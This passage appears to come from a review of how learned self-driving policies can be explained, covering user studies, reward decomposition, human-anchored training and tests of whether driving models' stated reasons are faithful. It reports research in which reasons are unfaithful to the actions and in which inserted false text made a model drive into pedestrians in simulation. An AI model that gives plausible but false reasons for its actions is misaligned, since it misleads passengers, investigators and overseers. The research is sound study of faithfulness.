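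For the tailgater, the paired test supports only the claim about the cause, that the car would not have made this detour if the following vehicle had kept its speed. To find out whether that vehicle would otherwise have hit the car, someone would have to rerun the scene with the car held in its lane. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues label the manoeuvre as one "to avoid an accelerating tailgater", which is a plausible reading but goes further than the test supports.

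| Claim | Does the paired test support it? | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| The following vehicle's behaviour changed what the car did | Yes, in this scene | Repeated runs of both versions |
| The gap mattered more than the speed | No, both changed together | Changing one at a time |
| Staying in the lane would have led to a collision | No | Holding the car in its lane |
| The car would have stayed out of the oncoming lane if it had been occupied | No | Adding an oncoming vehicle |
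| The car would do the same on other roads | No | Many scenes on several maps |
| The manoeuvre was acceptable | No | Evidence about the risk to others, and a judgement about the law |

### Four explanations of one manoeuvre

Suppose the same thing happens on a public road. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a vehicle 8 metres behind it reaches 14 metres per second. If neither changed speed or direction, they would collide in two seconds. The car spends three seconds in the oncoming lane, and the nearest oncoming vehicle is 150 metres away when the car enters that lane. These figures and those in the sample explanations are invented.

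The passenger mainly wants to know whether the car was in control and whether the danger has passed. Once the car is back in its lane, it could say: "We moved over because a vehicle behind was approaching fast. The nearest oncoming car was 150 metres away. We are back in our lane." The middle sentence gives only the measured distance, because the paired test doesn't show that the policy took it into account. If the passenger wants more, an app could add that the strategy has been tested mainly in simulation.

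The oncoming driver has a different complaint, because the car used their side of the road to deal with somebody else's driving. During the manoeuvre, they can tell what the car is doing only from its indicator and movement. Afterwards, the operator could write: "Our car entered your lane for three seconds because another vehicle was approaching it quickly from behind. You were 150 metres away at the start and about 90 metres away at the end. You had priority, and we are reviewing whether our cars should do this." Whether the manoeuvre was justified matters more to this driver than what caused it, and the operator admits in the letter that it has not yet decided.

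A crash investigator needs a timeline, the original recordings and measurements clearly separated from inferences. If the manoeuvre had ended in a collision, the report might read: "The following vehicle was 8 metres behind and closing at 4 metres per second. The car began moving left 0.4 seconds later. In 100 simulated replays with the following vehicle held at 10 metres per second, the car stayed in its lane 97 times. We have not established whether braking or staying in the lane would have prevented the collision." The investigator would also need the software version and the car's settings, because another version might behave differently.

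An engineer needs to know what to change. With Gigaflow's cautious settings, driving the wrong way at 10 metres per second loses about 0.275 points a second, or about 0.8 over three seconds. A collision at that speed loses 4 points, whoever is at fault. If the smaller reward terms are ignored and the detour itself is free of risk, a three-second detour the wrong way scores better on average whenever the chance of a collision from behind is above about one in five. With the weakest penalty for driving the wrong way, the same detour loses less than 0.001 points, so it scores better with almost any risk of a collision from behind.

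The engineer could therefore write: "The policy moves over when a vehicle close behind is travelling faster. At the current settings, moving over earns more expected reward if the risk of a collision is above about 20 per cent. We don't know whether the network estimates that risk or simply avoids fast vehicles behind the car." If it only avoids fast vehicles, the car might also swerve for an ambulance that would have braked in time.

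The four explanations include different facts, but they must not contradict one another. If the investigator's report says that nobody knows whether the manoeuvre prevented a crash, the passenger shouldn't hear that it did.

### What people do without an explanation

People who receive no explanation tend to invent one. The 16 drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed had formed folk theories about their cars, or informal explanations based on experience. One driver's car had swerved round a deer but driven through large boxes and potholes, which suggested to him that it could recognise only some obstacles. Another thought the car stopped when too many things were moving around it, as if it were overwhelmed.

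The drivers used such theories to decide when to trust the automation. One, for example, avoided using it in crowded tourist areas. A mistaken theory can therefore be dangerous. A driver who believes the car reliably avoids animals might be slow to brake for one.

Drivers struggled even to guess at the causes of some behaviour. Several described phantom braking, in which the car slows sharply for no visible reason. One suspected that the shadows of overpasses caused it, while another said, "I don't really understand what triggers it". They had little chance of finding out. Only one of the Tesla owners, who lived in California, could obtain her car's data logs, and she hadn't looked at them until the researchers asked.

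The study shows that drivers who are given no explanation are left with theories that they act on and can't easily correct. It doesn't show how common or accurate these theories are, because 12 of the 16 participants drove Teslas, 13 were men, and the researchers did not compare the theories with the cars' software.

### Purposes, mechanisms and alternatives

To find out which explanations people prefer, Gyevnar and colleagues showed 54 people short animations of traffic seen from above and asked them to explain what one car did. Each person watched seven of 14 scenes and answered four prompts about each. For one prompt, they gave only a description. For the others, they explained why the car took these actions over different ones to reach its goal (which the researchers call a teleological explanation), how the scene influenced it (mechanistic), and what changes would have made it act differently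 (counterfactual).

Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations on five-point scales. They rated explanations that gave purposes or mechanisms slightly higher than counterfactual ones. Relative to the counterfactual prompt, the estimated gain in quality was 0.10 for mechanisms (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and 0.09 for purposes (0.05 to 0.13). For trust, both gains were only 0.04, and the interval for purposes included zero.

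Readers gave higher ratings to explanations that they thought mentioned the car's goals or intentions, whatever prompt the writers had answered. This perception was the best predictor of both quality and trust, and mattered more than the prompt. Even when the prompt asked only for a description, 38 per cent of the answers mentioned a purpose. Ratings were much the same whether or not the writers had been told that the car was driving itself.

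These results suggest that a passenger will probably welcome an explanation that gives a purpose, such as "to keep clear of the car behind". They don't show that such explanations help people understand a learned policy. The people who wrote the explanations had seen only an animation, so they were guessing at the car's reasons, and readers rated how satisfying the guesses were, not whether they were true. Readers also reported whether an explanation let them judge when to trust the car, but nobody tested whether they could.

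The low ratings for counterfactuals are also not evidence against contrastive explanation. The prompt for purposes was a contrastive question, why the car acted as it did "over different actions", whereas the prompt for counterfactuals was to imagine a different scene. An explanation of the tailgater manoeuvre can therefore give the reason the car left its lane instead of staying in it, without listing all the circumstances in which it would have stayed.

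### What a wrong explanation does

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated driving study of what happens when the driving is good but the explanation is wrong. In the study, 232 people in the United States watched videos of a car dealing with hazards such as erratic drivers and pedestrians in the road. Each person watched nine scenes three times, with identical driving but different explanations. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was that it was braking for a pedestrian. The two wrong explanations were that it was braking for a cyclist and that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

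| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Preferred to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

After adjusting for differences between people and scenes, the researchers estimated that an explanation that misstated only the reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and one that misstated both the action and the reason lowered it by 2.29 points. Among explanations that misstated the action, confidence was a further 0.45 points lower if the stated action would have caused an accident.

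The loss of confidence in the driving may be reasonable, though it surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving was the same. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist might have misidentified the pedestrian, and a similar mistake could affect its driving next time. A passenger can't tell whether the fault lies in the car's perception or only in the software that writes the explanations.

The study has limits. The participants' average age was 23.6, nearly three quarters were women, and seeing each scene three times probably made the errors more obvious. The study also had no version without an explanation, so it shows that wrong explanations are worse than accurate ones, but not whether accurate ones are better than none.

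Wrong explanations of unfamiliar driving could have the opposite effect, because passengers may not recognise that they are wrong. Anyone can see that a pedestrian isn't a cyclist, but few passengers could tell whether a car changed lanes late because of traffic or because its reward function ignored timing. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without expertise tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway, so in such cases a convincing false explanation could do more harm than an obviously wrong one.

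### Do explanations improve judgement?

Explanations may mainly calm people down, since much of the evidence in their favour measures feelings. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) asked people where they would sit in different kinds of car. Among those who chose a different seat when a driverless car came with explanations, 83.3 per cent said they would feel relieved and relaxed. *From the Head or the Heart?* (2021) reports that explanations given before the car acts can raise trust more than later explanations or none. Neither finding shows that people became better at recognising when the car was wrong.

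Vague explanations can hide a car's perception errors. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) describes a virtual-reality experiment with 39 passengers in which one set of explanations was deliberately vague enough to do this. It called every traffic light a "traffic sign" and every cyclist a "vehicle", so a passenger could not tell whether the car had seen a red light or a green one. The more specific explanations exposed such errors. The paper also cites research in which placebo explanations, which convey no real information, had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

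Yet some explanations do affect what people do. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) reviews an experiment in which drivers heard why the car was acting, what it was doing, or both. They drove most safely when they heard both and least safely when they heard only what it was doing. According to Kaufman and colleagues, though, the drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting.

Gyevnar and colleagues also describe research in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict whether a simple program would judge someone to be over the alcohol limit for driving. A car in traffic is much harder to predict, but this research is evidence that the explanations improved people's understanding, not just their comfort.

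Displays can make people more aware of the situation without changing their trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting what the car had recognised had this effect. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examined automation that failed without warning in a driving simulator. Its models suggest that displays can affect how drivers take over by improving their awareness. This evidence is limited and concerns drivers who can intervene, not passengers who can't.

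The objection is therefore right about many of the measures but too strong as a general claim. Testing it properly requires cases where the car is wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 unusual manoeuvres are sound and ten are mistakes, and that without explanations people accept 70 per cent of each kind. They judge 66 correctly, accepting 63 sound ones and rejecting three mistakes. If a soothing explanation raises acceptance to 90 per cent of each kind, they judge 82 correctly. Their overall accuracy improves, but they catch only one of the ten mistakes instead of three.

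A good test would therefore report results for sound manoeuvres and mistakes separately. It could also ask people to predict what the car will do when the facts change. Someone who has understood the tailgater explanation should expect the car to stay in its lane if the vehicle behind keeps its speed. They should be unsure what it would do if a lorry were approaching in the oncoming lane, because the paired test didn't cover that.

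### When to stay silent

The explanation of the tailgater manoeuvre for the passenger is 24 words long, which takes nearly ten seconds to say at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute. The manoeuvre lasts three seconds. If the car started explaining during the swerve, the passenger would have to listen at the worst moment and could do nothing useful with the information. The car should wait until it is safely back in its lane.

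A driver who has to take over a partly automated car first needs an instruction, such as "Brake now", rather than an account of why the software can't cope. One expert interviewed by Suryana and colleagues asked for takeover warnings that were clear and early enough for a driver to respond. A long explanation could use up the time the driver has to do so.

The car should also avoid giving a reason when nobody knows why it acted as it did. After phantom braking, it could report that it slowed sharply, has found no obstacle and has saved the recording. Making up a plausible cause, such as a shadow or an animal, would be worse than admitting that the cause is unknown, because the driver might rely on the made-up cause to decide when to trust the car.

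Messages to people outside the car should be especially restrained. A sign telling a pedestrian that it is safe to cross implies that no other vehicle will endanger them, which the car can't guarantee. The car can slow down and stop clearly, and leave the pedestrian to check the other lanes.

Ordinary driving needs little commentary. A passenger who can see a red light doesn't need to hear about it, and extra information can be tiring. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* cites a study in which showing the car's planned path increased trust, but showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

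The late lane change leaves plenty of time to explain it in advance. A screen could show the coming right turn a block early, so the passenger would know that the turn was still on the route. It should show a planned lane change only if the software has such a plan. A policy that chooses one action at a time may not have one, and then the screen should show only the route.

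## How can reasons be drawn from a learned driver, and are they the true ones?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning turns numbers about the scene into a probability for each action. That calculation contains no reasons in the ordinary sense, so engineers have to construct them. They can experiment on the policy, or train a network to produce explanations in sentences as well as drive. Either method can produce an explanation that is believable but false. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually determined the action, which a passenger usually can't check.

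### Taking road users away

Gigaflow's training uses a policy network, which chooses the actions, and a value network, which estimates how much reward the car can expect from its present situation onwards. The training algorithm uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues applied their test, which removes road users one at a time, to both networks.

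For the policy, they calculated the mutual information between a road user's presence and the car's action, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. Suppose a car brakes with probability 0.9 when a cyclist is present and 0.1 when the cyclist is absent. If both versions of the scene are weighted equally, the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It would be 0 bits if the cyclist made no difference to the braking, and 1 bit if the car always braked when the cyclist was present and never otherwise.

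For the value network, they measured how much each road user lowered the estimated value. The result can differ from the one for the policy. A car speeding towards a queue at a red light makes the scene more dangerous, so it lowers the estimated value. But it may not change the policy's action, because a self-driving car stuck in the queue can't do anything about it.

Removing road users one at a time can also miss a cause. If two pedestrians are crossing together and the car would brake for either of them, it still brakes when one is removed, so both appear irrelevant. Testing every combination would solve this, but ten road users have 1,024 combinations.

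The researchers also mapped value over the road surface. They placed the car at every point on a stretch of road, pointed it along the nearest lane and recorded the value estimate. On a sharp corner, the estimates were lower at higher speeds. Near another vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour, the danger zone for a stationary car lay in front of that vehicle, where the vehicle would hit it. For a faster car, the zone shifted behind the vehicle, where the car would run into it.

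An engineer could use a map like this to help explain the late lane change, by comparing the value network's estimates for the two lanes at every distance from the turn. If the estimates were equal until the last 30 metres, then by those estimates there would be no benefit in moving over early. But the policy network doesn't use the value network while driving. The map is therefore good evidence about why the habit developed in training, and weaker evidence about what triggered one particular lane change.

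### Splitting the expected reward

A value estimate is a single total, so it can't show whether a car gave up comfort for safety or the other way round. In reward decomposition, the network learns a separate estimate for each term in the reward function, such as collisions, progress and comfort. Since the total reward is the sum of these terms, the estimates add up to the overall value, and an engineer can compare two plans term by term.

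Suppose the late lane change happened on a street with cars parked along the right-hand lane, and a door might open on any of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the expected reward | Move over a block early | Move over two seconds before the turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.30 | −0.12 | +0.18 |
| Progress | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Comfort | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
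| Total | 0.58 | 0.68 | +0.10 |

The late change is less comfortable, but it scores better overall because the car spends less time in the riskier lane. The table also shows that moving over early would score better if engineers cut the weight on safety to less than about 44 per cent of its present value and the car still expected the same events.

The table shows that something makes the right-hand lane look riskier, but not that the parked cars are the cause. Removing them from the scene would test whether they are. The table also has no row for anything the reward function leaves out, such as the passenger's alarm.

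How accurately the table reflects the software's reasons depends on how the software chooses. If it always picks the option with the highest expected reward, the table shows the actual basis of the choice. Gigaflow's policy outputs action probabilities directly, so a table like this would describe the incentives that shaped its driving habits.

Rachum and colleagues used a breakdown of this kind to explain a change during training. Their simulated car drives on a four-lane highway and earns this reward at each step:

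reward = −1 for a collision + 0.4 × speed + 0.1 × lane

Here speed is scaled from 0 (20 metres per second) to 1 (30 metres per second), and lane position from 0 (far left) to 1 (far right). In the first million steps of training, the car learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 4 to 37 per cent. By four million steps the rate had reached 85 per cent. Then the car began to speed up and crashed more often.

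The breakdown shows that training made the car less safe because the extra reward for speed outweighed the extra collision penalties. Each step at 30 metres per second instead of 20 earns another 0.4 points, so two and a half such steps offset the penalty for one collision, not counting the future reward lost by crashing.

### Explaining a habit

Sometimes a pattern of actions needs explaining even though no single action looks odd. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to a tenth of all requests. The song may suit any one of those requests.

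Their proposal, behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning, uses the kind of score described earlier for late lane changes. Formally, a behaviour measure is any function m that assigns a number to a policy π:

m : Π → ℝ

Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ the real numbers. A higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they suggest

m(π) = average of [1 − probability of slowing down], over scenes close behind another vehicle

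If a policy slows down with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such scenes, its tailgating score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4. Engineers choose the scenes in advance and can get the score without simulating any driving. They can also calculate how a small change to any of the network's parameters would affect the score. A measure can also compare two actions, for example by subtracting the probability of moving over from the probability of staying in the lane.

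Rachum and colleagues demonstrated their measure on six highway scenes in which steering left, steering right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later. The measure averages the probability that the policy makes the same choice again. They propose adapting three existing methods to explain why this average is high.

- Data attribution looks for the training experiences responsible. Each experience pushed the network's parameters in some direction, and if that direction also raises m, the experience strengthened the habit. The method covers only one round of training at a time, so it misses experiences that mattered by leading the car into new situations later.
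- Shapley values divide the behaviour among the policy's inputs, by comparing the policy with and without each input across every combination of the others. The result might be that the distance to the vehicle ahead adds 0.23 to the score while relative speed subtracts 0.11. This deals with the problem of the two pedestrians, but the exact calculation becomes impractical beyond about 20 inputs.
- Counterfactual policy explanation searches for the smallest change to the policy that would bring m to a chosen level. Lowering the crash score from 0.7 to 0.1, for instance, might require only that the car slow down more often when a vehicle is close ahead. There may be several equally small changes, and the search finds just one.

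Rachum and colleagues haven't built any of these adaptations, so the scores in the examples are only illustrations. Choosing the scenes is also difficult. If engineers measure overtaking in scenes where the slower car is 20 metres ahead, a policy that overtakes just as often but pulls out at 10 metres will get a misleadingly low score. Somebody also has to notice a habit before anyone can measure it, as with the red-light trick in Tartu.

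### Teaching a machine's idea to people

A learned policy might also rely on an idea that people have no word for. The closest test of whether people can learn such an idea comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to find new concepts in AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

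The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that might represent concepts, without deciding beforehand what to look for. They tested whether another AI program could learn each candidate concept, to make sure it contained usable information. They also checked that each one was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games mathematically and looking for features that the human games lacked.

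Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied example positions for each concept for a fixed time. All four played better afterwards than in their baseline test. With only four players, some of the improvement could be due to practice or chance. But the experiment measured what people could do after the lesson, whereas most studies of driving explanations ask passengers how they feel.

Driving lacks much of what made this possible. A chess player can set up the same position again, try another move, and use a strong program to check which was better. Whether a late lane change was a good idea depends partly on how the driver behind reacts, which no program can look up. Grandmasters also have years of training and want to learn, while most passengers only want to reach their destination. Engineers, safety drivers and driving examiners are probably best placed to learn new ideas from a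 car.

Researchers could still copy the design. They could pick out a pattern in a driving policy and check that a second policy can learn it from examples. They could then show those examples to driving examiners and ask them to predict what the car will do in new scenes. Good predictions would show that the examiners had understood the pattern, but researchers would need separate evidence that it was safe.

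### Cars that put reasons into words

Some driving models produce a reason in plain language along with a planned path. The best documented is NVIDIA's Alpamayo series of vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output both text and driving actions.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a driving model. Its engineers started with a model that could already discuss images and taught it to predict a car's path over about six seconds. They then trained it on 700,000 video segments of human driving, each with the driver's path and a short text linking a decision to its causes, such as slowing down because of a speed bump.

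To write these texts, annotators watched the two seconds before a decision and noted what might have caused it. They then watched the next six seconds and chose the decision from a fixed list of seven for speed and eight for steering. People checked roughly a tenth of the data, and the language model GPT-5 labelled most of the rest. The texts therefore record what an observer took to be the cause, because there was no record of what the driver had been thinking.

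The finished model writes its reason before it plans its path. A separate component produces the path by refining random noise into a series of accelerations and curves. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this component uses the model's internal record of the images and the car's recent movement as well as the text. So it can base the path on the images without using the reason.

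NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to bring the two closer together. For one reward, another AI model graded each reason from 0 to 5 against the reference text. For a second, a program converted the path into simple movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compared them with the intention in the text. The model earned 1 point if both speed and steering matched, and 0 otherwise. A third reward covered the quality of the path, including collisions, comfort and closeness to what the human driver did.

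| Training | Grade for reasons (0–5) | Agreement of reason and path (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasons only | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reward for reasons and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reward for reasons, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo only for giving good reasons, the reasons improved but matched the driving less often. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasons and the driving fixed that. But the program that scores agreement gives 0 points whenever it can't match the text to a decision on a fixed list. One self-play policy reversed at a junction to make room for a turning car, and the list has no entry for that. If Alpamayo did the same and described it accurately, it would get no points for agreement, so training would discourage the description, the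 manoeuvre or both.

NVIDIA has since released larger and smaller versions. Alpamayo 2 Super, released on 4 August 2026 for commercial use, outputs paths, chains of reasoning and driving intentions, according to TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*. In November, NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, meant to run on a car's own computer. Engineers would have to retest the link between reasons and driving in each version, because a smaller model may use its text differently.

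Stating reasons may help these models drive. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a version that produced only paths. But a model can also drive well in that simulator without stating reasons. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents a camera-only policy that is about 150 times smaller than Alpamayo 1.5, scores higher in the same simulator, and takes less than a day to train on one machine.

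Even if a model drives better when it writes a reason for its action, that reason may not be the true one. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning functional if it improves the result and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the action. Testing for faithfulness requires an experiment.

### Editing the reason

If the stated reason determines the path, changing the reason should change the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited text and the same images.

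Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they also tried paraphrases and subtracted the shift those caused. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table shows each edit's remaining effect as a share of the camera-blanking effect, calculated from their results on 349 recorded driving events.

| Edit to the stated reason | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
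|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision, such as right instead of left | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| Negate the decision | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 14% | 2% | 4% |
| Replace the text with meaningless filler | 3% | 1% | 17% |
| Delete the text | 0% | 7% | 26% |

AutoVLA depends more on having some text than on what the text means. Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to the meaning, though much less than to the images. A wrong reason can make the model plan a bad path, but deleting the reason changed its planned path no more than paraphrasing it did, so the model seems to plan much the same path without a reason.

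Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments at Uber in the CARLA simulator for *VLADriveBench*. Their results for a model called ORION show that agreement between a model's stated intentions and its driving can be misleading. ORION's intentions matched its driving in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The text shortened the planned path at 81.9 per cent of steps. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it at 81.4 per cent of steps, and the single word "depicts", repeated, did so at 90.4 per cent.

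So the meaning of ORION's text doesn't control its speed. The text and the driving agree because both respond to the same images. Someone who only watched ORION drive and read its reasons couldn't notice this.

In Alpamayo 1.5, the text strongly affected the driving. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a reason about a car that wasn't there, the model had travelled 20 metres less than normal after about six seconds. They also placed real obstacles in the road and inserted text that said the road was clear. The model always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane.

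These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road, because Alpamayo learned from real images and may have relied more on the text when given CARLA's simulated ones. But the experiment shows a conflict for designers. The text can explain the driving only if it influences the driving, and then a false sentence can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting how far the text can affect decisions that matter for safety, or catching false statements before they reach the component that plans the path.

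### When words and driving agree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons described the driving correctly. They took scenes in which a model had said it would move left or right and looked at which side its planned path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched the direction it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is about the rate expected by chance.

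This comparison may understate how well the Alpamayo models' statements match their driving. Many of the statements concern a nudge, which NVIDIA defines as a brief shift to one side to leave more room for an obstacle. A car that nudges left and then returns to the middle of its lane could easily end up slightly right of where it started, especially on a bend. In its own check, NVIDIA examined the movements along the way, which may partly explain why it found much better agreement. A fair test would measure the car's position as it passes the obstacle.

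Foutter and colleagues tried to make a driving model more consistent by rewarding it for passing checks made by a second model, Pinocchio, which they built. Pinocchio checks five links among the camera images, the scene description, the stated justification, the decision and the path. On 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, the share of outputs that passed all five checks rose from 28 to 61 per cent. Training for accurate paths alone raised it to 43 per cent, with a slightly smaller path error.

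They point out that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, because a model could choose its path from the images and separately write a reason that fits. To test faithfulness more directly, they edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model got both the reason and the path right in 7.6 per cent of them, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement, but both models failed in more than nine scenes out of ten.

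Removing objects gives more encouraging results for the text. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had named as its reason, the new reason no longer mentioned it. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated move changed from a nudge right to a nudge left, but its path stayed almost the same.

A model that can answer questions about causes doesn't necessarily drive well either. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what was influencing a car, what was merely nearby and what would happen if something changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Models that answered more accurately did not tend to plan better paths. When the researchers described a change to the scene, such as a green light turning red, most models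 either overreacted or planned nearly the same path as before.

### A familiar motive for an unfamiliar act

All these models learned to give reasons from commentary on human driving. This may work fairly well when the model drives like a human. It is riskier for a policy that has learned to drive differently from people, because the commentary covers only human motives.

Suppose engineers attach such a commentary to the policy that changes lanes late, and it outputs "Changing lanes because a gap opened on the right." There was a gap, and a human driver might well have that reason, but if the reward gave the car nothing for moving over early, the gap only made the lane change possible. Engineers could test this by rerunning the scene with a gap a block earlier. If the car still waited until two seconds before the turn, the gap didn't determine the timing. Without such a test, people could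 accept the familiar motive and miss what was new about the driving.

### Checking an account by its predictions

One reply is that an explanation written after the fact could help passengers, examiners and engineers if it lets them reliably predict what the car will do next, even without access to its inner workings. Someone who correctly expects a colleague to arrive late on rainy days can likewise plan meetings without knowing why it happens.

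This is a reasonable standard, but the predictions have to cover cases where rival accounts disagree. Suppose one account is that the car changes lanes as soon as a gap opens, and another is that it waits until just before the turn whatever the traffic. Engineers test both in 100 new scenes. In 70 of them, no gap opens until the last moment, so both accounts correctly predict a late change. In the other 30, a gap opens early, and the car still waits in 27.

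The account based on gaps is right in 73 of the 100 scenes, but in only three of the 30 that could expose a mistake. The other account is right in 97 of the 100 and should replace it. The hidden stop lines in Tartu were also a test that could expose a mistake, and an account in which cars gave way because of the lines would have failed it.

An explanation that passes the test may still fail in another city or after a software update, so engineers would have to repeat the test each time. It also covers only the question it was tested on. Knowing that the car always waits until just before the turn to change lanes lets a passenger expect the next late lane change, but it won't help a crash investigator determine whether the car had detected the cyclist beside it.

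## Should learned drivers be trained to drive more like people?

A car that drives as people expect needs fewer explanations, so engineers might prefer to train strange habits away instead of explaining them. One way is to train the car only to imitate human drivers, but this requires a lot of recorded driving, and the car's errors build up. Several research groups therefore keep reinforcement learning but pull the policy toward a model of human driving, called a human anchor, during training.

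### How a human anchor works

Cornelisse and colleagues first fit a neural network to recorded driving. For any scene, this network gives a probability for each movement a human driver might make. They then freeze it and train the driving policy by self-play, with a penalty for diverging from the frozen network. Training adjusts the policy to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and the penalty is part of that number:

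total loss = self-play loss + λ × average of D

D = sum over all actions a of τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a))

τ(a) is the probability the anchor gives to action a, and π(a) is the probability the policy gives to it. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how strongly training pulls the policy toward the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues used 0.075. A weight of zero would give ordinary self-play.

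Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap, and the anchor waits with probability 0.9 and goes first with probability 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has no penalty. If the policy waits half the time, D is 0.37, and if it waits one time in ten, D is 1.76. Training can still produce a policy that goes first more often than people do, but only if that earns enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

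The average covers the scenes the policy encounters during training, not those in the recordings. The anchor therefore still influences the policy when the car is somewhere no recorded driver has been, though its predictions are probably less reliable there.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to know how little human driving an anchor needs. Their main example used 30 minutes, in 200 nine-second clips from Waymo's public traffic recordings. In each clip, an expert drove a Waymo car by hand. The policy then practised for 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was the very short one described earlier.

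They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in human replay, and compared them with SMART, the imitation-trained traffic model.

| Policy | Human driving it learned from | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
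| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. But it more than doubled how often the car left the road. The share of trips that reached the destination without either problem hardly changed, from 96.7 per cent without the anchor to 96.8 per cent with it. Hitting another road user is usually worse than clipping a kerb, so this is probably a good trade.

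The remaining collisions were also milder. The researchers estimated how much each impact would change the car's speed, which is a good predictor of injury. The change exceeded 15 miles an hour in 23.3 per cent of at-fault collisions without the anchor, compared with 2.0 per cent, or about one collision, with it. The largest change fell from about 33 to 17 miles an hour.

Much of the improvement seems to come from driving less hurriedly. Episodes lasted about two thirds longer with the anchor, averaging 64 steps instead of 38. The anchored car was typically 5.6 metres ahead of or behind where the human driver had been at the same moment, compared with 13.3 metres without the anchor. In the researchers' videos, the anchored cars also keep larger gaps, avoid cutting in and give way at junctions.

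### Recorded people do not react

Replaying recorded human traffic probably favors a policy that matches human timing, because the people in the recordings were reacting to the driver the policy replaces. If that driver slowed down and another car pulled out, the other car will pull out in the replay too, even if the policy is already speeding through. A real driver might have seen the policy's car coming and waited, so some of the collisions that the anchor prevents may happen only in the replay.

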